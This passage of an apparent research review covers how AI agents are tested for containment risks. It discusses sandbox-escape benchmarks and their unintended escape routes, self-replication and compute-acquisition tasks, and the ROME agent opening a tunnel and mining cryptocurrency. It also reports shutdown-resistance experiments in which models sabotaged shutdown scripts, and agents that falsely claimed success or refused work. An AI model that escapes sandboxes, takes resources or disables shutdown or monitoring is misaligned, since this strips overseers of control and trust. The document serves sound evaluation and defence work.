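Marchand and colleagues also gave the two models a hint that named the weakness. Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on the hard tasks, while GPT-5 improved little. Much of the difficulty for Opus 4.5 was evidently in finding the weakness, which it might also have managed with a longer run. Across all tasks, the success rate rose by about the same amount each time the token budget grew by the same factor.

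For the revised version, Marchand and colleagues added newer models and raised the token budget to 100 million. The table uses that version's full results to show success rates per run and, in the last column, the number of tasks each model solved at least once.

| Model | Token budget | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
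| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 9 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 10 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 14 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 14 of 18 |
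| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 18 of 18 |

The table's figures differ slightly from those in the text for the first round, probably because the table leaves out some runs interrupted by errors. It also lists two level 5 successes for Opus 4.5, both on the same task, while the text reports none.

The revised paper's 56% for Opus 4.5 matches the last column (10 of 18). It is comparable to Mythos Preview's 100%, not its 0.84, because it isn't a success rate per run.

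The two measures can differ widely. If an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its runs at a task, its chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2 and five runs, that is 67%. Mythos Preview solved its hardest task once in five runs, so another five runs could easily have produced no success. The count of tasks solved is still the more relevant measure for containment, because an agent that can retry needs only one success.

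Part of the improvement comes from a larger token budget. The newer models had 40 times the token budget of the older ones, and Marchand and colleagues found that a larger budget helps. Opus 4.5 was not run with 100 million tokens, so it is unclear how much of the gap between it and Opus 4.6 is due to the model.

Mythos Preview did better at level 5 than at level 4, which suggests that the time a human expert would need for a task is a poor predictor of how hard it is for a model. Level 4 has only two tasks, though, so this is weak evidence.

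### What a missing flag can mean

A run may end without a flag because the agent tried everything it could think of and failed, or because it refused, gave up or invented an answer. Marchand and colleagues found all of these in the transcripts of the first nine models. In failed runs, the Claude models kept trying until the tokens ran out. GPT-5.2 stopped early in 92% of its failures. DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 70% of its failures and submitted an average of 12 wrong flags per run, including 55 in one run.

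GPT-5.2's success rate was only 0.27, well below that of the older GPT-5. The first version of the paper suggested that changes in training might have weakened its skills as an agent. But about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained phrases typical of a refusal, and the revised version attributes a large fraction of the failures in models like this one to refusals. A developer who treated 0.27 as the limit of GPT-5.2's ability might be relying on refusals that a different prompt could prevent.

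Successful escapes also vary in length, which the flag doesn't show. Most took fewer than 25 messages, but more than a tenth of those by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 took over 100. In a company with working alarms, the longer attempts would give defenders much more time to notice. Because the benchmark assumes that nobody is watching, its scores give the chance that an agent escapes an unmonitored container and can't be used to estimate the chance that it escapes unnoticed.

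### Four routes that nobody planned

The flag is supposed to prove that the agent exploited the planted weakness. During development and analysis of the transcripts, Marchand and colleagues found four ways to get the flag without doing so. Two bypassed the container's own defences because the virtual machine still accepted widely known default login details and the agent could reach it over the network. In the other two, a model exploited a second flaw in the virtual machine's old kernel instead of the planted one.

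Each of these runs would have produced a correct flag. The researchers found the substitution by reading the transcripts, then removed the unintended routes. They describe requiring an exact match to the flag as a way to prevent reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the test intends), but it only prevents an agent from passing with a made-up answer.

One of the four routes also makes the results harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 found this route on the level 5 task where the revised table lists two successes in five runs for the model. The table counts successes by any route the same way, so readers can't tell from it whether Opus 4.5 managed the hard exploit that the task's rating is based on.

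Reading transcripts to find the escape route can also miss cases. For the revised version, Marchand and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, review the runs, partly to find unexpected approaches. It declined to classify some transcripts, especially those with exploits that it judged harmful, which a tester would most want to check. The review covered only the original nine models, not Mythos Preview or the other newer ones.

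### Crashes

Many failures in the longer runs ended with a broken sandbox. Marchand and colleagues checked whether the newer models' failed runs ended with consecutive commands that all returned the same error, and compared those errors with known signs of a crash. By this test, the sandbox had crashed in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, 20 of 31 for Opus 4.6, 19 of 30 for GPT-5.4-Pro and 15 of 32 for GPT-5.5.

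The crashes often came early. In the median crashed run, the sandbox stopped responding after 4% of the model's turns for GPT-5.4-Pro and 16% for Mythos Preview. Some agents spent the remaining turns guessing at flags or trying to tell the evaluators that the environment had failed.

Counting these runs as failures is fair, because an attacker who crashes the target doesn't get the data. But an exploit that corrupts the kernel may need only a small correction to work, and an agent with a fresh virtual machine could try again. None of Mythos Preview's failures shows it running out of things to try in a working sandbox, so its score of 0.84 is probably a lower limit on its ability.

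The search found 75 crashed runs. In 57 of them, the failure was in the container or the software that manages it. The other 18 left the whole virtual machine unresponsive, usually after a kernel exploit. When AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it said its main concern about agents at the time was accidental damage to infrastructure. These 18 runs show how an agent can cause such damage while doing what its testers asked.

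The search was also limited to failed runs. If an agent read the flag and brought down the virtual machine in the process, the benchmark recorded a success, so the search would have missed the damage.

### How two other benchmarks check for escape

SandboxBench is part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for the Inspect framework. According to Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, it has 15 challenges: eight on escaping a container, three on exfiltration (sending a secret out through a filtered network) and four on finding planted secrets. To pass an escape challenge, the agent must write a specific marker to a specific file on the host. A separate container then checks for the marker, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports. This standard is stricter than SandboxEscapeBench's, where an agent can earn the flag just by reading a host file.

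The check on exfiltration is weaker. The scorer looks for the secret in the agent's output, on the assumption that an outside website has echoed it back. As documented, an agent that printed the secret file from inside the container would also seem to pass. A log kept at the sandbox boundary would show whether any data had left.

The published baselines cover only older models. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each passed the same five of seven escape challenges, with hints about the techniques in their prompts. Because GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, matched GPT-5, the test is a poor measure of the difference between them. Inspect Evals has not published results without hints. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the three with results on all 15 challenges, passed 11. One of its four failures was on a challenge about a cloud service that the test environment doesn't contain, so no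 agent could have passed. The reference scripts in SandboxEscapeBench would have exposed this fault before the run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed a challenge that uses a container with default settings and no planted weakness. An agent should be able to pass it only by finding a new technique or a real flaw in Docker. Each of SandboxEscapeBench's 18 public tasks has a planted weakness, so its scores measure what an agent can do after somebody has made a mistake or neglected an update.

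AgentEscapeBench covers web browsers and small virtual machines as well as containers. It separates finding an exploit from proving that it works. The agent explores freely in one virtual machine and saves its final exploit to a file. The scorer then shuts that machine down, starts a new one and runs the file there, so a success can't depend on something the agent altered while exploring. The file also gives testers an exact record of the escape route. Reading and writing outside the sandbox count as separate results.

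The benchmark also includes controls with no effective boundary, which any working exploit file should pass. If an agent fails to escape from a real sandbox, the testers therefore know that the scorer could have registered a success. AgentEscapeBench's *Sandbox Families* also lists a proof type for crashes, but the developers have switched it off because they haven't validated it end to end.

### A fuller record of an escape test

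An escape test should record at least four things besides the flag.

| Record | Where to collect it | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The transcript, and a system trace that leaves the virtual machine as it happens | Whether an agent without a flag tried, refused or gave up, and how much noise a successful agent made |
| Route | The same trace, with the virtual machine's login and network records | Whether the agent used the planted weakness |
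| Crashes | The virtual machine monitor, in successful runs as well as failed ones | When the sandbox failed and at which layer |
| State of the outer layer | Snapshots of the virtual machine before and after, and a recorder on the real host | What else the agent changed after escaping, and whether it tried to go further |

In the nested design, a recorder in the virtual machine's kernel can capture the system trace both before and after the agent escapes the container. But a third of the tasks involve attacking the kernel layer. A successful attack could disable the recorder, and a crash could lose the last events, which may be the most informative in the run.

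Closing an unplanned escape route can also interfere with recording. In one task, Marchand and colleagues blocked the second kernel flaw by switching off eBPF, which AgentSight and AgentLoupe use to record events. To trace that task, testers would need an older kind of recorder or one in the virtual machine monitor.

The real host needs monitoring too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model broke out of an ordinary virtual machine when told to, and froze the host along the way. A recorder on the host can't follow the agent's steps, but it can detect the virtual machine monitor starting a shell or opening files it has never needed before. Either would be a strong sign that something inside has escaped.

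Some of this checking can happen before any agent runs. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) groups SandboxEscapeBench with *SandboxEval*, which probes a test framework for data leaks, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access. A similar probe from inside the container could have found the default login details before a model did.

### Escaping when told to and escaping unasked

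SandboxEscapeBench tests capability (whether an agent can escape when told to), not propensity (how often it escapes unasked). A model could solve all 18 tasks and never leave a sandbox on its own initiative. In its summary, AISI specifies that advanced models can reliably escape common misconfigurations "when prompted to do so".

Reports of escapes often blur capability and propensity. In one story widely shared on social media, a researcher eating a sandwich in a park received an email from Mythos Preview and learned that the model had escaped. According to *The Myth, The Model, The Sandwich*, a personal blog post that quotes Anthropic's system card, a simulated user had told an early version of the model to escape and contact the researcher, so the escape and the email were evidence of capability. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on propensity, because nobody had told the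 agents to leave their sandbox. National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* lists that attack among recent containment failures.

The four unplanned routes fall somewhere in between. The agents had permission to do anything necessary, so they broke no rule. But the instructions also told them to look for weaknesses in the container's runtime, configuration or kernel, and logging in to the virtual machine with a default password doesn't really fit that description. These runs suggest that an agent with a clear goal will take whatever route works, but they don't show whether it would respect an explicit limit.

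Testers could use the same nested sandbox to measure an agent's propensity to escape. They would keep the planted weakness but replace the instruction to escape with ordinary work, such as repairing a program. In one version, the agent could finish the work inside the container. In another, it would need a file from outside but be told not to leave. Comparing the two would show whether an agent is more likely to escape when it meets an obstacle.

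A propensity test would need different scoring, because an agent that knows nothing about a flag has no reason to submit one. The flag file would serve as a decoy, with a recorder that raises an alarm when any process from the container opens it. The alarm would miss failed escape attempts and escapes in which the agent never opened the file. Both are part of the result in a propensity test, so the trace matters even more than in a capability test. The testers would also need far more than five runs per task, because by the paper's confidence intervals, no successes in five runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 43%.

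## Testing for compute acquisition and persistence: RepliBench and the ROME training runs

An escape test ends when the agent reaches the flag, so it doesn't show whether the agent could then pay for more computing power, copy itself onto new machines and keep the copies running. AISI released a benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025 to test those abilities in staged tasks. In December 2025, a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba reported that, while it was developing a model called ROME, an agent had diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, which the team had not set up a test for. RepliBench produces clear scores but simulates much of the outside world. The ROME observations come from real servers, but few details about them have been published.

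### The RepliBench tasks

Autonomous replication means that an AI system creates copies of itself that can spread across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* identifies four abilities an agent needs to do this, using an engineering method that breaks a failure down into the events required to produce it. The agent has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain money or computing power, deploy itself on new machines, and keep its access to them while avoiding human control. Twenty families of tasks test parts of these abilities. AISI gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.

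The tasks run in Inspect, inside a sandbox. Where possible, AISI replaces outside services, such as payment processors and cloud providers, with simulated versions. The table lists the five families that AISI gives as examples. The last column, inferred from the task descriptions, names a change that testers could check without relying on the agent's own report.

| Task family | Domain | What the agent has to do | State that would confirm success |
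|---|---|---|---|
| AWS signup | Obtaining resources | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks | An active account in the provider's records |
| Pass KYC check | Obtaining resources | Get past a simple "know your customer" identity check with generated images | The checking service's decision |
| Weight exfiltration | Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Files on the other server that match the originals |
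| Recursive replication | Replicating onto compute | Deploy working copies of itself across a network of machines | A running copy that can do the same task again |
| Command and control | Persistence | Build a system for directing a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Machines that respond as the specification requires |

All of these are capability tests, because the agent is following its instructions. In the persistence domain, AISI measures whether an agent could keep a copy running for a long time, not how often an agent doing ordinary work leaves an account or a scheduled job behind. *SOCK* (2025), another replication benchmark, criticizes earlier experiments for often leaving out persistence and giving too little weight to practical limits such as the cost of computing power.

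AISI scores each ability separately. If replication requires all of these abilities, a model that lacks some of them probably can't replicate, but a model that passes every task might still fail to carry out the whole sequence. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes a test that joins several of the steps, in which an agent breaks into a machine, copies its weights and software there and gets the copy running.

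### Success rates by domain

AISI tested seven models. The best, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It scored above 50% on the hardest variants of 9 families.

These figures use pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. By the formula in the previous section, an agent that succeeds in 7% of its attempts at a task has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A family can therefore count among the 15 even if the model usually fails at it. Pass@10 is reasonable for steps that an agent could retry unnoticed, but less suitable for an identity check, where a real provider might block an applicant after several failed attempts.

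The models were best at obtaining computing power. They could navigate providers' websites, choose suitably sized machines and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but none passed the identity check. They could copy weights past weak defences but struggled with more realistic ones. They also struggled to deploy themselves on new machines and to keep a deployment running.

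AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published around 18 December 2025, tracks success over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. These figures cover a different set of tasks from the earlier result and summarise performance differently, so 15 of 20 and 60% can't be compared directly. Obtaining compute and money was still easiest, and replicating and persisting were still hardest.

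Both sets of results are old for this field. The escape tests show that agents in 2026 are considerably stronger, so AISI's figures are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

### Simulated services can bias a score in both directions

AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of the real actions. A simulated cloud provider may lack the fraud checks and manual reviews of a real one, and an agent that replicates on the internet has to complete many steps in a row without anyone noticing. Success in the simulation therefore probably overstates what the agent could do outside it.

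A simulation can also lower the score. AISI found that some models noticed they were in a simulated environment and refused to finish the task. Others skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, stopped early despite instructions to continue, or claimed to have done the work without doing anything. Like GPT-5.2's refusals in the escape tests, these failures don't show that the model lacks the ability, so they weaken AISI's argument, which relies on models lacking certain abilities.

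A record of attempts also helps to explain why an agent failed. If an agent fails to open a cloud account, the simulated provider's log might contain six rejected applications, one abandoned form or no requests. Six rejections suggest that the agent tried but couldn't do it. If the log is empty, the transcript may contain a refusal or a false claim of success.

Because the testers run the simulated provider, they have the records of both the agent and the service. With a real provider, they would have only the agent's records, and if the agent opened an account under an invented name, they might not know which account to ask about.

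### How the ROME team traced the firewall alerts

*Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes ROME, an open-source agent model with 30 billion parameters, and the software used to train it. Most of the paper covers training methods and benchmark results. The security incident is described in a few paragraphs in a section on data.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the ROME team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound filter or an outside break-in.

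But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system records and training traces, and found that the unusual outbound traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the model's logs for those episodes, the team found that the agent itself had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

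Wang and colleagues highlight two actions that they say no prompt requested and no task needed. The agent opened a tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address. Because the cloud machine makes the first connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop the outside computer from sending traffic back through the tunnel. The agent also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for training.

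The evidence thus came mostly from the firewall and the transcript. The firewall detected the traffic but couldn't show why it occurred. The transcript, which hadn't raised an alarm by itself, linked the traffic to the agent. A firewall can't record processor use, and Wang and colleagues don't say what measured it.

The ROME team's sandbox software, ROCK, can apply a separate network policy to each sandbox, pass outbound traffic through a controlling proxy, collect logs centrally and report each sandbox's resource use. The team doesn't explain whether these features were switched on at the time. If they were, it is odd that the first warning came from the cloud provider's firewall. The team's first guess, a configuration mistake, may also have been partly right. The agent may have used such a mistake, because it could only open a tunnel to the internet if the outbound filter let it.

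### How strong the ROME evidence is

The account doesn't give any dates, incident counts, processor hours or amounts of money. The team writes that it combined its logs and analyzed them statistically, but it published only the resulting categories and didn't release the logs with the paper. Outside readers therefore can't calculate how often the behavior occurred or check how well the alerts match the episodes.

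ROME's training used over a million trajectories (records of an agent working through a task). If, for illustration, one run in 100,000 led to mining, testers would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AISI usually runs each task ten times. Behavior this rare could therefore appear repeatedly in training but would almost never appear in a benchmark.

It is also unclear which model was responsible. Press reports, including Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), name ROME, but the passage in *Let It Flow* refers only to "the agent". The passage first describes how the team generated trajectories, a step that used several different models. It then attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The agent could have been ROME, an earlier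 version of it or another model that was producing training data.

The published evidence also does not rule out an outside compromise. The match between the traffic and the agent's tool use is evidence against an intruder working on the servers independently of the agent, but much weaker evidence against malicious code in the training material. The team built tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and an agent that installs a project runs the project's setup script. If such a script contained a miner, the traffic would still coincide with a tool call, and the log would show that the agent made the call.

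heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled out prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads. The paper makes a narrower claim, that no prompt had requested tunneling or mining. A few details would help to settle the matter: the exact commands, the owner of the outside address, and the account that would have received the mined currency. A command that the model wrote itself would point to the agent, while a known criminal's account in a downloaded script would point elsewhere. Wang and colleagues publish none of these.

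A later post on X, attributed to the team, gives a different account. In it, a model was given the security task of investigating abnormal processor use on a server, and it simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to find. According to the post, everything happened in a strictly isolated sandbox and had no outside effect. That is hard to reconcile with firewall alerts and a tunnel to an external address, unless the post concerns only one of several episodes. If the post is accurate, the mining was a bad way of doing the security task and had little to do with acquiring resources.

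The team found the tool calls in the logs, so the agent's actions probably started the traffic. It remains unclear why the agent took those actions. Wang and colleagues quote no reasoning from the model and don't show that mining ever helped it finish a task, so calling the behaviors "instrumental side effects" of training doesn't establish that the agent wanted computing power as a means to some end.

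ROME's training method offers a simpler explanation for how such behavior could continue once it had started. In the reinforcement learning stage, a run earns a reward *R* only if it passes all the tests. The method divides the run into steps, each usually ending in a tool call, and gives a step that lies *d* steps from the end a weight of γ^*d* × *R*, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Every step in a successful run therefore gets positive weight, including useless or harmful ones. An agent that opened a tunnel and then passed the tests would become slightly more likely to open a tunnel again, even if it had no reason to. This doesn't explain the first occurrence, and it applies only if the incidents happened during reinforcement learning.

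The team responded by creating training examples in which an agent encounters a hidden security risk and acts safely. Axios reports that the team also tightened restrictions on the model. The paper's evaluations cover tool use, general agent tasks and terminal work, but the paper doesn't give a figure for how often the unsafe behavior occurred afterward.

### Recording compute acquisition

The ROME agent, as described, took processors that the team had already paid for, so the cloud account's log would have shown no new machines and the bill might not have changed. To detect this, testers need to measure use per process and compare it with an allocation. For each processor, they subtract the time used by approved jobs from the total busy time. Suppose a graphics processor is busy for 58 minutes in an hour, with 40 spent on training and 11 on the model's own text generation. The remaining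 7 minutes are unaccounted for. A meter that reports only the total would not reveal them, because a busy processor is normal during training.

The approved share can change from minute to minute. In the ROME team's system, demand for processors peaks when a new batch of agent runs begins, then falls as all but a few long runs finish, and the software moves idle processors to other work. A miner that ran during the quiet periods would slow training very little and could look like an improvement in efficiency. The meter therefore has to record which job held each processor at each moment. It should also identify each job by its container and program file, because a process can easily change the name it displays.

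*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published test that compares agents' resource use with an allocation. Each agent managed an online service on a Kubernetes cluster and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. It could do so by starting replicas (extra copies of the service). The researchers ran ten trials per model and compared the number of replicas each agent created with the number the task needed. In a second version, the instructions forbade the agent to consume cluster resources, which conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast.

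| Model | Trials with more replicas than needed | Replicas created in ten trials | Same, with resource use forbidden: trials over need | Same, with resource use forbidden: replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| o4-mini | 60% | 32 | 0% | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 44 | 70% | 35 |

Claude Sonnet 4 has an overuse rate of zero in both versions, even though in the second it created 20 replicas after being told not to use any cluster resources. The overuse rate doesn't count these replicas because use is measured against what the task needed, not what the instructions allowed. A test for escalation should compare use with the agent's written permissions.

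The rate also doesn't show how large the excess was. GPT-4o, which isn't in the table, created more replicas than it needed in only one of its ten trials, but it created 38 in total. If two replicas per trial were enough, as the Claude results imply, the other nine trials produced at most 18, so that one trial produced at least 20. Testers should report the largest excess as well as how often one occurs.

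Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the models tend toward uncontrolled self-replication. That seems too strong. The agents had permission to work on the cluster and used a scaling command that the researchers had given them, and a cautious human administrator might also start a spare copy. The result is better evidence that the agents manage resources poorly than that they were trying to spread. In a follow-up scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an automated process regularly shuts down services to reclaim resources, and the testers check whether the agent replicates itself in response.

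If an agent rents a new machine through the testers' cloud account, the bill provides a second record alongside the control service's request log, confirming how long the machine ran and what it cost. The log is more useful for stopping a run, because the bill may arrive after the run has ended. The bill is also a good check on the log, since a charge with no matching request means the log is incomplete or someone used a route other than the control service.

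Neither record identifies the run if many agents share a credential. The simplest solution is to give each run its own credential with a spending limit and to attach the run's number to every machine that credential creates. Testers can then trace a charge to the machine, the credential, the run and the tool call.

An agent that signs up with a different provider, as in RepliBench's AWS task, leaves no record in the testers' cloud account. The only evidence would be traffic to the provider in the boundary log and perhaps a payment record, if the agent spent the testers' money. Mining on someone else's machine would be even harder to attribute.

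### Matching an alert to one run among thousands

The ROME team linked traffic to agents by time. That works well when few agents are running, but the team's sandbox software can manage tens of thousands of environments at once. If 1,000 agents each make a tool call every 30 seconds, any one-second window contains about 33 calls, so every firewall alert will coincide with some agent's action, even if no agent caused it.

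Wang and colleagues write that the traffic coincided with "specific episodes", which suggests that they narrowed the match further, but they don't explain how or say how many agents were running. A stronger test would check whether episodes with the suspicious commands produce alerts and whether similar episodes without them produce none. The second check needs as much care as the first, because it distinguishes a cause from a coincidence.

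Better records would make most of this unnecessary. If each sandbox has its own network address, the firewall entry identifies the sandbox directly. If all the sandboxes on a server share an address, the server must record which container opened each connection before the traffic leaves. A kernel recorder can then identify the process responsible, and the connection time needs to be matched only against that one agent's tool calls.

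### Checking for persistence before and after a run

The event schema's rule for persistence relies on comparing snapshots from before and after a run. The comparison has to cover several places, and it misses something different in each.

| What to compare | Innocent change | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts, groups, login keys and rules on who may act as root | A database package creates an account for itself | An account that the agent created, used and deleted during the run |
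| Scheduled jobs, for the system and for each user | A package schedules a weekly clean-up | A job that ran once and removed itself |
| Services and startup files, with a hash of each program they run | A web server registers as a service | An unchanged entry that loads another file the agent has altered |
| Running processes and open connections | A test server is still running | Anything that stopped before the final snapshot |
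| Access keys, roles, machines and disk images in the cloud account | A second machine that the task called for | An account with another provider |

Accounts deserve particular attention because OpenAI's agents left persistent ones behind in 2026. The ROME tunnel belongs in the row for processes and connections. It may have existed only as a running program with an open connection, so comparing files could miss it. Wang and colleagues don't report how long it stayed open or whether it would have survived a restart.

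Like logs, both snapshots are more trustworthy if testers take them from outside the sandbox, for example by copying its disk and memory. Testers need to take the second snapshot right after the agent's final answer, before any clean-up. A continuous system trace records changes that the agent makes and reverses between the two snapshots.

A list of places where an agent could set up persistence will never be complete, so testers can also restart a copy of the sandbox after the test, with no agent connected, and record which processes start. Any process that starts must come from something stored in the copy, even in a location nobody thought to check. Moving the copy's clock forward may trigger jobs that would otherwise wait for days. The copy should run on an isolated network that logs attempted connections, in case a job tries to contact an outside machine. Running the same procedure on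 an untouched sandbox shows which processes start normally.

For training systems, this check also protects later runs. ROCK can save a sandbox's current state as an image and start other sandboxes from it. If an agent has left a scheduled job in the saved state, every sandbox started from that image will contain the job. The first snapshot of each new run would then include the job, and comparing that snapshot with the state at the end would show no change. Testers therefore need to compare the saved image with the last image they verified, as well as with the state at the start of the run.

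## Testing whether an agent disables shutdown or monitoring

An agent can also exceed its task by removing oversight components, the parts of an environment that testers rely on to watch the agent or stop it, such as loggers, monitors and shutdown scripts.

To test whether an agent will interfere with a shutdown or monitoring component, testers put the component where the agent can change it and assign a task that the component hinders. After the run, they check whether the component is still in its original state. Asking a model what it would do takes less work. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) gives a small model invented shutdown scenarios and a choice between KEEP and STOP, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation. A changed component doesn't demonstrate that motive either, but it shows what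 the agent did when it had the tools to act.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran an early test of this kind on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*, o1 tried to deactivate an oversight mechanism in 5% of the runs in which it had reason to believe that testers were monitoring it and would shut it down for acting on its goal. In one example, the goal was to maximize the number of protected areas for endangered species. Transformer soon added that the instructions in these runs had told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. A model that removes an obstacle under such an instruction is arguably doing what the user asked, and later tests have raised the same doubt.

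### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published the best-known version of the test in 2025. The agent must solve a short series of easy math problems in a Docker container, requesting each one with a command. After the third problem, a notice warns that the machine will shut down when the agent requests the next one. That request triggers a shutdown script inside the container, where the agent can access it. An agent that complies makes the request and doesn't finish the series.

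BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week replication in which the environment checks after each run for a marker file that exists only if the agent interfered with the shutdown. The score is the proportion of runs with that file. The software labels these runs "correct", so someone skimming the results could mistake interference for compliance.

In its first round of tests, Palisade asked each model to allow the shutdown. TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* reports 100 runs per model. Among OpenAI's models, codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time.

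Palisade later tested 13 models, varying the instruction and running each condition about 1,000 times. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes many of the results, and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports another result for Grok 4.

| Model | Instruction about shutdown | Runs with interference | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | None | 88% to 95% | Thorstad |
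| GPT-5 | Allow it, in the user's message | 0% | Thorstad |
| o3 | Allow it, in the user's message | 2% | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | Allow it, in the user's message | 72% | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | Allow it even if it interrupts the task | 67% | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | Allowing it outranks every other instruction | 2% | Thorstad |
| Grok 4 | A stricter instruction to allow it | 97% | Live Science |
| o4-mini | Allow it even if the task is unfinished, in the system prompt | 23% | BlueDot |

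The highest and lowest figures for Grok 4 come from similarly strict instructions. The difference is most likely due to where the instruction appeared. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions to a model and comes before the user's message. BlueDot notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is surprising because developers generally put their most important rules there.

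An explicit instruction to allow shutdown therefore has a large effect, but the size and even the direction of that effect depend on the model and on where the instruction appears. No single percentage from these experiments describes how often a model resists shutdown in general.

### The conflicting-instructions objection

The user has asked the agent both to solve all the problems and to accept a shutdown that prevents it from finishing them. An agent that disables the shutdown script may be resolving this conflict badly rather than trying to escape control. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025).

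They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the agent's next action after the notice was to request another problem.

| What the agent was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown before the notice | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
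| The same, and that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, with the shutdown request moved to after the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully in the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

The 7% doesn't mean Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Many of the agents submitted their answers early, saved their work or read a file, none of which would produce Palisade's marker. Some took no action because they thought that was how to accept the shutdown, and the strict count recorded these attempts to comply as failures. Palisade's count has the opposite fault, because it includes only successful sabotage and leaves out agents that tried to change the script and failed. Testers need both measures to know both what an agent tried and what it achieved.

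The fully successful prompt also combined two changes. It specified which instruction took priority and told the agent to keep requesting problems, so the results don't show how much each change contributed to the improvement from 84% to 100%.

BlueDot's replication used Palisade's own code and marker file, so it avoids the difference in counting. When the system prompt included the instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini interfered in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 0 of 100 with prompts modeled on DeepMind's. The true rate with the DeepMind-style prompts could still be up to about 4%, but the drop is too large to be chance. The 15% rate is lower than Palisade's 23%, a gap at the edge of what chance would explain with 100 runs.

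Rajamanoharan and Nanda designed the condition with the newer model to provoke any survival drive, because Palisade's notice had threatened only the machine. Compliance stayed at 100%. This is weaker evidence against a survival drive than it seems, because an agent that thinks the threat is staged has no need to protect itself. Gemini reasoned about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs, and in 89% when the instructions had warned of the notice.

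Moving the shutdown to the end of the task is a better control because it keeps the original instructions and removes only the conflict between shutting down and finishing the task. The agents no longer resisted after this change, which is good evidence that they had interfered in order to finish their work.

### Palisade's reply and what remains

Palisade responded to criticism that its prompts were ambiguous by testing clearer wording. Resistance to shutdown fell, but Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* quotes the group's finding that a stringent prompt "often does not eliminate it". Palisade added that agents in real use will often face conflicting instructions. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written, so part of the disagreement comes from differences in wording.

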